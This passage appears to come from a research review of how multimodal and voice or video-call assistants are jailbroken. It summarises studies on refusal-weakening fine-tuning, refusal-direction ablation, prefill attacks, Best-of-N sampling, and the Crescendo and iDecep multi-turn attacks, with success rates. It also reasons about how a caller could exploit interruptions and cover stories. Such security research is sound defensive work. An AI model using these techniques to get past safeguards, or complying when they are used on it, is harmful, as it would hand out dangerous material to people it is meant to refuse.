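The result for single forms is better than one might expect from the two-causes account. Writing a plain request on a slide did little to get it past Qwen2.5-Omni, so a caller who only copies a forbidden question onto a card may gain nothing. The laboratory attacks that succeeded with written requests usually also changed the wording or the setting.

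Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the lower refusal rate for split requests purely to mixing inputs, but the mixed versions also broke the request into pieces, which can weaken refusals even in typed text. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, splitting up the sensitive words worked on 34% of the requests to GPT-4 and 59% of those to Claude. Wang, Li and colleagues would need a typed version with the same split to separate the two explanations, and their 11 versions do not appear to include one.

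Either explanation is a problem for video calls, because users normally point the camera at something and ask about "this", which splits the meaning of a request between speech and picture. The test used clean slides and typed text or synthetic speech, which are much tidier than the input from a real call.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Training a model on images after safety fine-tuning might undo some of that fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and trained Llama-2 separately on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of conversations about pictures. They asked the models 330 forbidden questions from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

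Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, tested whether hidden harmful examples in the new data caused the damage. They used classifiers to remove unsafe text and pictures from LLaVA's training data before using it to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to process images. Zong and colleagues had run a similar check with Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5. They removed the 247 unsafe examples they found in the training data and trained the model again.

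The table shows how often each model failed on typed harmful requests before and after the new training. Zong and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, so their rates are not directly comparable with the others.

| Study | Starting model | New training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
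| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| Zong and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | LLaVA data, original | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| | Vicuna-7B | LLaVA data, cleaned | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA data, cleaned | 10.4% | 54.4% |

Safety fell in every case. Removing harmful examples from the training data helped only a little in Zong and colleagues' test, so those examples explain at most part of the loss, though the classifiers may have missed some. Safety also fell after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, which contain only text, so images aren't a necessary cause.

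The 54.4% figure is an average that depends mostly on WildJailbreak, a set of requests already disguised as jailbreaks. On the other set, SorryBench, failures rose from 6.5% to 26.2%, an increase close to what Qi and colleagues found when they trained the same model on LLaVA-Instruct. Training Llama-2 to process images seems to have weakened its resistance to disguised requests much more than its resistance to ordinary ones.

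Some of the caution the models lost was unnecessary. XSTest, a set of typed questions, includes 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Vicuna answered 74% of them before its visual training and 91% afterwards. Lee and colleagues likewise report that Llama-2's needless refusals fell from 68% to 20%. The models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless questions.

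The starting point for Llama-2 is uncertain, however. Lee and colleagues report that it refused 68.0% of the harmless questions, while Zong and colleagues report that it answered 68.4% of them. Both teams identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so different phrase lists or system prompts may explain the conflict.

Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples does far more damage. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. A caller can't retrain the assistant, so this is mainly a concern for companies that let customers customise their models. The result also suggests that safety training didn't change the model deeply, since so few examples had such a large effect.

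### Teaching refusals with pictures

As a remedy, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 pictures with about 3,000 instructions and answers. Of the pictures, 977 are harmful, and each comes with an answer that explains why. The other 1,023 are harmless, and each comes with one acceptable instruction and one harmful one, so a model can't learn to refuse from the picture alone. The set covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hate speech. GPT-4 with vision wrote the instructions and answers.

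The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples from the model's original training. This fine-tuning took less than an hour on two graphics processors. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same ordinary examples and text-only safety data. The table shows how often each version failed to refuse.

| Test | No added safety data | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
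|---|---|---|---|
| Typed harmful request, no picture | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful instruction about a harmless picture | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmful picture | 72.6% | 56.6% | 0.2% |
| FigStep (a request written in a picture) | 90.4% | 87.0% | 0.0% |

This study is the best evidence for mismatched generalisation in a model that accepts images, because the researchers changed the safety data and kept the rest of the training the same. With text-only safety data, the model refused every harmful request typed without a picture, but followed 85% of the harmful instructions typed alongside a harmless picture. Some of those instructions may have been milder than the AdvBench requests in the first row, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result matters for video calls because the model always receives a picture when the camera is on.

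Lee and colleagues found the same difference with another training method, which teaches a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Training on text-only preferences cut failures on typed requests from 65% to 41%, but failures on pictures only from 95% to 91%. Training on preferences that included pictures cut those rates to 20% and 14%.

Refusals seem to transfer between subjects more easily than between kinds of input. In another experiment, Zong and colleagues left every privacy example out of a smaller training set of 500 pictures. The model still refused all the harmful privacy pictures in the test.

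#### Mixed in or added afterwards

Lee and colleagues also tried VLGuard on their version of Llama-2, either mixing it into the visual training or using it in a separate stage afterwards. The last column shows the average score on three tests of ordinary image understanding.

| Version | Failed on typed requests | Failed with pictures | Refused harmless XSTest questions | Ability with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
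| No VLGuard | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3 |

Adding VLGuard afterwards made the model much safer but much less useful. Almost all of the measured drop in ability came from one of the three tests, MME, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. The other two scores fell by about five and three points. The MME result makes the overall drop look worse than it was, because a score near zero may mean that the model refused to answer or used the wrong format, not that it could no longer interpret images.

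The needless refusals are harder to dismiss, and they appear to contradict the "almost no cost" in Zong and colleagues' title. The difference is probably due to the 5,000 ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues included in fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues seem to have used VLGuard alone in their separate stage. When Zong and colleagues did the same, their model also refused 58% of the harmless questions, compared with 19% when the ordinary examples were included.

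Mixing VLGuard into the visual training avoided most of the needless refusals, but typed requests still succeeded 45% of the time. The model never failed on FigStep, but it failed on 39.5% of the SIUO test, where the picture and the question are each harmless but a helpful answer to the two together would be unsafe. The low average of 3.1% hides this difference, which matters for a camera assistant because a caller's picture and question can easily be harmless on their own.

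Lee and colleagues proposed merging two models by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with 40% from the version with VLGuard added afterwards and 60% from a version with extra training in visual conversation. They report that the merged model kept most of the first model's safety and most of the second's ability.

### Refusal as a direction

The experiments so far treat the model as a box with data going in and refusals coming out. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked inside 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. A model processes each token in a few dozen steps, called layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long vector of numbers, its activation. The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the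 other:

$$r=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}}x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}}x(t)$$

They computed this difference at many layers and positions, and kept the vector that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions. They then changed the models' activations in two ways. Removing the part of every activation that points along $r$,

$$x' = x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x,$$

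where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one, greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless ones. One model, asked about the health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. On 159 harmful requests, the success rate for Qwen 7B rose from 7% to 79%. For Llama-2 7B, it rose from zero to 23% with the model's default system prompt, but reached 80% without that prompt. This suggests that a system prompt can sometimes keep a model refusing after the edit, although Qwen's system prompt made little difference.

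Users of a consumer app can't edit activations, but Arditi and colleagues also found that certain jailbreak strings discovered by computer search suppress the refusal direction. Text alone can therefore have a similar effect, and a picture or a sound might too.

#### The signal when inputs are mixed

Wang, Li and colleagues used this method to investigate why Qwen2.5-Omni refused fewer split requests. They calculated the refusal direction $v$ from typed requests and measured how far each input moved the activation $h$ along it:

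$$p(x)=\frac{\left(h(x)-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\right)^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}$$

An average harmless typed request scores 0 and an average harmful one scores 1. Harmful requests in a single form, whether typed, spoken or written on a slide, stayed above 0.9 from layer 16 on. The split requests reached about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped sharply and recovered only to about 0.7.

The researchers also calculated a separate refusal vector for each kind of input and compared it with the one for typed text using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

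| Input | Cosine similarity to typed text | Length relative to typed text |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Writing in a picture | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Writing in a video | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Split between typed text and another input | 0.73–0.86 | 0.45–0.72 |

For split requests, the vector was about half to three-quarters as long as it was for typed text, and it pointed in a somewhat different direction. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in signal strength to the change in length and 10% to the change in direction. On this account, the model has a refusal mechanism that works across input types, but split requests activate it too weakly.

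They then trained small add-on modules that strengthen the signal when needed. Across three models and eight datasets, the modules raised the average refusal rate from 70% to 91%, and the researchers report that the models still responded normally to harmless requests. This result supports their account but doesn't prove it, because adding a refusal direction also causes refusals in cases unrelated to mixed inputs, as the yoga example showed.

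Real scenes may differ from typed text more than the slides did. At most layers, the model's activations for the slides had a similarity of at least 0.85 to those for the typed request. For realistic generated pictures of the same subjects, the similarity fell from about 0.7 to 0.6 in the later layers. Some of that gap reflects changes in meaning, since a generated picture never matches a sentence exactly. But a caller's camera mostly shows scenes and objects, so the slide experiments may underestimate the problem on a call.

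#### More than one direction

Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. For example, refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model can't do. However, pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals.

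*Minionese* (2026) reviews two further challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This would fit the STOU results, in which models often answered requests they could identify as dangerous. No one has yet examined whether the two directions are also separate when the harm appears on camera.

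Lee and colleagues tried to find where in a model visual training weakens safety. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 of such models as especially important for safety. Visual training changed the activations there considerably. Freezing those layers during the training preserved some safety, but freezing the upper layers didn't, even though visual training had changed them more. Freezing layers 6 to 14 helped mostly with typed requests, as one would expect if the original safety training mostly used text.

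### Training on text, sound and video together

Developers could train a model on all kinds of input together instead of adding visual input to a finished text model. The open models that researchers have tested do this only partly. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the typical design as separate encoders that feed a language model already pretrained on text. None of the studies above compares two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained jointly, so the evidence on whether joint training helps or harms safety is indirect.

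It is most encouraging for speech. Speech produced almost the same refusal vector as typed text in Qwen2.5-Omni, and the model refused spoken and typed requests at similarly high rates. But the same closeness has a drawback, which *The Alignment Curse* (2026) sets out as a theorem. If speech and text with the same content produce nearly the same internal states, the model's answers must also be nearly the same. A simple version of the argument assumes that the answer depends on the input only through those states. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that speech and text give to any set of states. Then

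$$\left|P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{speech})-P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{text})\right|\le D$$

If $D$ is 0.05, a jailbreak that works on 60% of typed requests must work on at least 55% of spoken ones. The model's refusals and weaknesses both carry over to speech. Better speech understanding therefore removes the gap in coverage as a cause of failure, but not competing objectives. Jailbreaks already known from typed chat may become more useful to callers as speech models improve, if they are short enough to say aloud.

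Combined inputs remain a problem even after safety training aimed at them. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) describes training open models on four sets of safety data, two with text alone and two with pictures and text. Safety improved most on the kinds of input that matched the training data and much less on others. After training on pictures and text, MiniCPM-o 2.6 still had an attack success rate above 20%, by the benchmark's own measure, when the input combined a picture, sound and text. The benchmark tests harmful requests without any jailbreak techniques.

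The researchers then converted one text set and one picture set into four forms each: text, picture with text, sound with text, and all three together. They trained a separate copy of MiniCPM-o 2.6 on each of the eight sets. The copies again improved least on inputs that combined all three. Because each copy learnt from only one set, the experiment doesn't rule out that a mixture of all the forms would work better.

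Joint training therefore seems to narrow the gap for requests contained in a single input, especially spoken ones, but does not seem to close it for requests that depend on several inputs. The high rates of unsafe answers in the STOU tests of first-person video are consistent with this, although those requests also covered milder harms than AdvBench does.

### Whether more safety data would be enough

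VLGuard makes a good case for adding more safety data. Its data made up only 0.3% of LLaVA's visual training data, yet it stopped FigStep completely, and the protection extended to a subject that the researchers had left out. A few hundred examples helped against plain harmful requests, and adding more increased resistance to typed jailbreaks. If this little data is so effective, a company with a large budget might cover speech, camera pictures and their combinations within a few rounds of training.

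Safety data is hard to make complete, partly because text, pictures, sound and video can occur in 15 different combinations. The harmful part can be in any of the inputs or only in their joint meaning, and in a live call the order and timing of the inputs also matter. Wei and colleagues argue more generally that larger models gain abilities faster than safety data can cover them, and that safeguards need to be as capable as the model they protect. They suspect that jailbreaks might be inherent in current training methods. In 2026, FAR.AI tried and failed to find universal jailbreaks for two leading models, which suggests that developers can make typed attacks much harder, though separate guardrails may have helped.

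Adding safety data also doesn't reliably restore the safety that other training has removed. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, it was 22.1%, four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning. The model learned refusals from the extra examples only by imitation, while OpenAI's original safety training had also used human feedback, so a better method might have lowered the rate further.

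The other difficulty is needless refusals, which can come from training a model to recognise the form of an attack instead of its harm. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' tests, but it also refused a harmless question placed inside the same role-play. ChatGPT's voice mode later did the same with famous jailbreak texts.

Safety fine-tuning can make a model refuse more harmless requests, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious the harmful requests are. After fine-tuning on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, LLaVA refused 19.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 8.8%. If an assistant received 100,000 requests, including 2,000 such questions and 100 harmful instructions about harmless pictures, then at LLaVA's rates the training would prevent about 87 harmful answers and cause about 208 more needless refusals.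 That would be worthwhile if the harmful answers concerned weapons, but not if they were about removing watermarks. The retrained model would still refuse fewer harmless questions than Vicuna did before visual training.

XSTest consists entirely of typed questions, so it is a weak test of a video-call assistant. Developers would learn more from tests that show the same bottle of bleach twice, once with a question about cleaning a sink and once with a question about poisoning someone. VLGuard already pairs each harmless picture with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, but it uses still images and typed text.

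## Studies of token-by-token generation and long conversations

Better training data still has to act on a model that writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product, in which each token depends on the input $X$ and on the tokens before it:

$$P(y\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid y_{<i},X)$$

The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of each token, given the tokens before it. Safety training can therefore make a harmful answer very rare by changing little more than the probability of its first token. Suppose a model starts to comply with a forbidden request once in 1,000 tries but finishes 90% of the harmful answers it starts. It will look safe in an ordinary test because it gives harmful answers only 0.09% of the time. If an attacker gets it past the first token, the rate rises to 90%.

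A model tends to continue a response the way it began because it learned from text with the same pattern. In pretraining data, instructions usually follow a promise to give them and rarely follow an apology for not helping. This tendency also keeps ordinary answers on topic.

### How deep safety training goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested whether real models resemble this example. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At every position $k$ in those answers, they compared the predictions of a safety-trained model with those of the pretrained model it came from. Their measure was the KL divergence,

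$$D_k=\sum_{v}P_{\text{safe}}(v\mid X,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{safe}}(v\mid X,y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v\mid X,y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ the model could write next. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained models predicted much the same words as the models without safety training.

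The pretrained models also appeared much safer when their answers began with a few words of refusal. Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. A pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by teaching the model to begin one.

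Qi, Panda and colleagues think the training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers for training don't write half a set of bomb instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, trainers score only what the model produces, and a model that refuses from the first word almost never produces a partly harmful answer for them to penalise.

As a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals. In half of these cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model practised stopping partway. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded.

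| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied generation settings (HEx-PHI requests) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement in the first two rows is unsurprising, since the model had trained on almost the same situation. The other rows are better evidence that shallow training causes jailbreaks, because the new data contained no examples of those attacks. But optimised text still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, so shallowness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The new training made the model only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred 49.5%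 of its answers, down from 51.8%.

In another experiment, fine-tuning Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers added a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's predictions, the rate reached only 4.6%. This helps explain why a handful of examples can undo safety training, because they need to change only the opening of the model's answers.

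### Later tests of the claim

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the shallowness by how much each token contributes to training. Training with the standard loss raises a correct token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.98 for the first word of a refusal if that word has a probability of 0.02, but only 0.02 for a later word that already has a probability of 0.98, so training barely changes the later word's score. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the weakness to incomplete learning at later positions.

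Lyu and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. But they regard an average of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and at 0.5 the training pressure is still half its maximum. The mathematical argument assumes probabilities close to 1, so it probably underestimates how much the model learns from later tokens.

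The same paper shows that models can switch to harmful content even after a long stretch of refusing. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful phrase at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. Training that only protects the opening of an answer, or even extends the refusal by a fixed number of tokens, would not fix this problem.

A model may continue a harmful answer even though its activations contain a clear sign of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examining the activations there. Those activations made harmful and harmless answers easier to tell apart as the answers got longer, while activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. This fits the evidence that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate inside a model.

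Training can extend the effect further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers. Teaching the examples in stages raised the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models, and the models also better resisted answer openings supplied to them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model write an explicit assessment and decision before it answers. Most of the change from training then occurs around the decision, after which the trained and untrained models converge. This method removes the dependence on a stock refusal phrase, but if the decision is wrong, there would presumably be little to stop the answer that follows. On a call, the assessment would also delay the first spoken word.

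These remedies have not removed the weakness from open models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that supplying the first words of a model's answer still reliably produces harmful answers in recent models, though only automated judges scored the results. The attacker needs control over how the model runs, which a caller doesn't have. A caller can ask the assistant to begin with a certain phrase, but the assistant still has to generate the phrase itself, and the safety training is strongest at that point.

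### Fifty tries at two per cent

A caller who can't dictate the opening can still hope for a lucky one, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. With a 2% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 64\%$$

Fifty tries at ten seconds each would take a little over eight minutes. But this calculation overstates the risk when 2% is the average success rate across a set of requests, because some requests are much harder than others. After 49 refusals, a caller has good reason to think his request is one of the hard ones, so his next try has less than a 2% chance of success.

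Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by letting the success chance vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. With parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the expected share of requests that still hold after $N$ tries is

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

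where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$, this shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, far more slowly than $0.98^N$. Take $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=19.6$, which also give an average of 2% per try. Fifty tries would then break about 40% of the requests instead of 64%, and a fifth would still hold after 1,000 tries.

The researchers used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to the request was less successful than a more elaborate attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

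Tries within a call also affect one another. Each refusal stays in the conversation, and the next answer depends on it. The caller may learn from a refusal and choose better words, or the app may end the call. Unless the app carries memory between calls, starting a new call removes the old refusals from the model's input and makes the tries closer to independent, as in the formula.

### Best-of-N with text, pictures and sound

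The random method in that comparison comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). It repeats a request with small random changes until one version gets an answer. The changes scramble or capitalise letters in text, alter the lettering and background in pictures, and alter the speed, pitch, volume and background noise in sound. The researchers used 159 requests from the HarmBench test set, with up to 10,000 versions of each in text and up to 7,200 in pictures or sound.

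| Model | Text | Pictures | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not available |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When asked once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. People reviewed every answer the automated judge flagged, which keeps the false alarms that build up over thousands of tries from inflating these rates. However, an incomplete answer counted as a success if it contained relevant information. The researchers also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, which an ordinary caller can't do.

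The audio result for GPT-4o is the closest of these to a call. It came from OpenAI's Realtime API, which took in and returned speech and powered ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode at the time. However, the inputs were clean audio files of human voices that a program had altered. At ten seconds each, 7,200 attempts at one request would take a caller 20 hours.

Most successes with text needed far fewer versions. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of successes came within the first 100 versions, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. Trying 100 versions of a request cost about $9 on GPT-4o. Adding an optimised jailbreak text before the request further reduced the number of tries needed. With audio requests, this raised the final success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 59% to 87%.

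Varying the input worked better than repeating it unchanged. After 500 audio attempts, varied recordings had worked on three times as many requests as identical ones for GPT-4o and nearly five times as many for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This may be relevant to video calls, because a caller who repeats a request never says it in exactly the same way, and the background noise and camera picture also change. It is unclear whether these small natural changes help as much as deliberate ones.

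When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the prompts produced harmful answers only 30% of the time for text, 25% for pictures and 15% for sound. A caller who saved a successful recording would probably have to play it several times, and someone who tried it once and saw it fail might conclude that the company had fixed the problem.

The researchers fitted the results with a power law, in which $-\log(\text{ASR})$ falls as $aN^{-b}$ for constants $a$ and $b$. When they used it to predict the final rate from 1,000 tries, the average error was 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law and attributes one reported departure at high $N$ to the limited size of the test sets. The disagreement makes predictions for hundreds of thousands of automated tries less reliable, but it matters little for a caller making 50 tries.

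### When earlier answers become input

The assistant's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one. If those answers already contain some forbidden material, the user can ask for more without naming it.

Crescendo, the gradual escalation that Unit 42 also tried on web products, relies on this. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the attack in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Each question builds on the model's latest answer. To see what the earlier turns contributed, they used a mild task, getting Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph with a swear word. They asked about the history of swearing, then about the history of a particular word, and then asked the model to use it.

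The model was 36.2% likely to comply with the middle step when it came alone and 99.99% likely when it followed the opening question. It was 99.9% likely to comply with the final request after both earlier steps, but only 17.3% likely without the opening question. When the final request named the swear word instead of referring back to it, the probability fell below 1%, even after both earlier steps. The swear word apparently mattered less when it came from the model's own answer than when it came from the user.

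This was one task on one model, and Russinovich and colleagues measured compliance by the first word of the reply. They also ran an automated version of the attack on 50 tasks from AdvBench, with GPT-4 writing the questions and judging the answers. The program held ten conversations per task, each with up to ten rounds. The attack succeeded in 56.2% of conversations with GPT-4 and 82.6% with Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten conversations succeeded for 98% of tasks with GPT-4 and for all tasks with Gemini Pro.

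The higher figures come from tests that allowed up to 100 questions per task and let the program delete and replace refused questions. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a multi-turn attack may look better because it searches more, not because the conversation itself weakens the model. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn prompts with the same harmful aims, counting one attempt at each, and still found that the conversations exposed more failures. This is better evidence that conversation itself has an effect, but a different program wrote the single-turn prompts, so their quality may explain some of the difference.

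Defences built for single messages can also fail over several turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model with circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers. In earlier work, this training cut the success of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, but an automated judge scored 54.2% of runs of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, as successful. The judge's scores didn't always follow the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers repeated five of the attacks by hand to confirm them.

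### Concealed intent

Crescendo in its original form rarely works on newer models. Wang, Sycara and Xie tested it with two attacking models in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, published in the Findings track of the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference. The attack succeeded on at most 3% of tasks against GPT-5 and on none against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In their own attack, iDecep, the attacking model discusses the dangerous subject from the beginning instead of starting with a neutral one, but it gives a respectable reason, and every later question fits that reason. The model picks out the parts of each answer closest to its real goal and asks for more detail about them, following several such leads in separate branches.

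The attack targets a recent change in safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its own output and give as much help as it safely can, whereas older models would simply refuse. This should make disguising a request less useful to an attacker, but the model can misjudge what is safe. Wang, Sycara and Xie found that it often declined the direct question but then offered a harmful alternative, which they call para-jailbreaking. The table shows their success rates with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus as the attacking model, on 100 tasks per column. The figures in brackets count successes that came only from a harmful alternative.

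| Target | AdvBench, text | AdvBench, with pictures | ClearHarm, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 86% (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% (0%) | 98% (0%) | 89% (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% (34%) | 65% (31%) | 53% (32%) |
| GPT-5 | 63% (51%) | 84% (61%) | 63% (52%) |

ClearHarm covers chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, so the attack wasn't limited to mild requests. But GPT-5 gave a direct harmful answer to only 11% of the ClearHarm tasks. The rest of the attack's 63% success rate on GPT-5 depends on a judge deciding that the model's alternatives were harmful, which is harder to determine than whether it answered the question. The paper also offers proofs that concealed intent raises the risk, but they assume that the attack leads the model into dangerous alternatives at least as often as the baseline does, so the evidence comes mostly from the experiments.

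The pictures were harmless images from the internet that suited the cover story. Adding them raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5 by 21 points, too much to attribute to chance in the choice of 100 tasks. The six-point rise for Claude could easily be chance. The attacking model also made a large difference. When the older GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the questions, the text-only attack succeeded more often on GPT-5 (79%) and less often on Claude (36%).

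The disguise does not explain the entire gap between iDecep and Crescendo. iDecep explores several branches and can ask for an answer again, so it may have had more chances to succeed. In practice, a patient and plausible conversation could still get harmful material from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 when gradual escalation no longer did. Their successors may be more or less resistant to this attack.

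### Applying this to a call

The studies of conversation used typed text, sometimes with still pictures. The closest test using speech is the 2024 test of ChatGPT's voice mode, where spreading a story over two turns made the jailbreak slightly more effective. It is a fairly safe inference that long conversations also weaken refusals on video calls, because the assistant's earlier answers are part of its input there too.

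Calls suit this kind of attack in some ways. People talking aloud naturally refer back to "that" or "the second one", as Crescendo does, and ten short exchanges fit into a few minutes. The user's surroundings could support a cover story, as iDecep's pictures did. However, Crescendo's program could delete a refused question, whereas a caller has to continue with the refusal in the history or hang up. In a long session, the app may also compress the early turns into a summary. This would help the attacker if the summary kept his claimed profession and dropped an earlier refusal, but it might expose him if the summary recorded what he was trying to obtain. These studies measured neither effect.

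The effect of interruptions is harder to assess. If a caller cuts off a refusal, the model's next answer still starts from its first token, where safety training has the most effect, so the interruption does not work like a supplied opening. Cutting off an answer that has begun to comply might be more useful to the caller, because Google's Live API keeps the harmful fragment in the history and the caller can ask the assistant to continue from there. This is an inference from how the API stores the conversation and from Crescendo's results.

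A caller might be able to steer a full-duplex assistant's answer in the middle of a sentence. Lyu and colleagues inserted phrases into a model's own answer and showed that it can change course mid-sentence. But a caller's voice arrives as the user's speech, which the model may treat differently.

A guardrail that checks an answer during the conversation may also trigger only after the caller has heard something harmful. How much harmful content the caller hears depends on how fast classifiers check the streamed output, and none of the experiments above measured their speed.

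GPT-5's harmful alternatives would be especially hard for such a check to catch. The model offers them after declining the direct question, so the opening seconds could sound like a proper refusal. A check that became less strict after detecting a refusal would miss the harmful content that follows.

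## Surveys of app prompts and tool permissions

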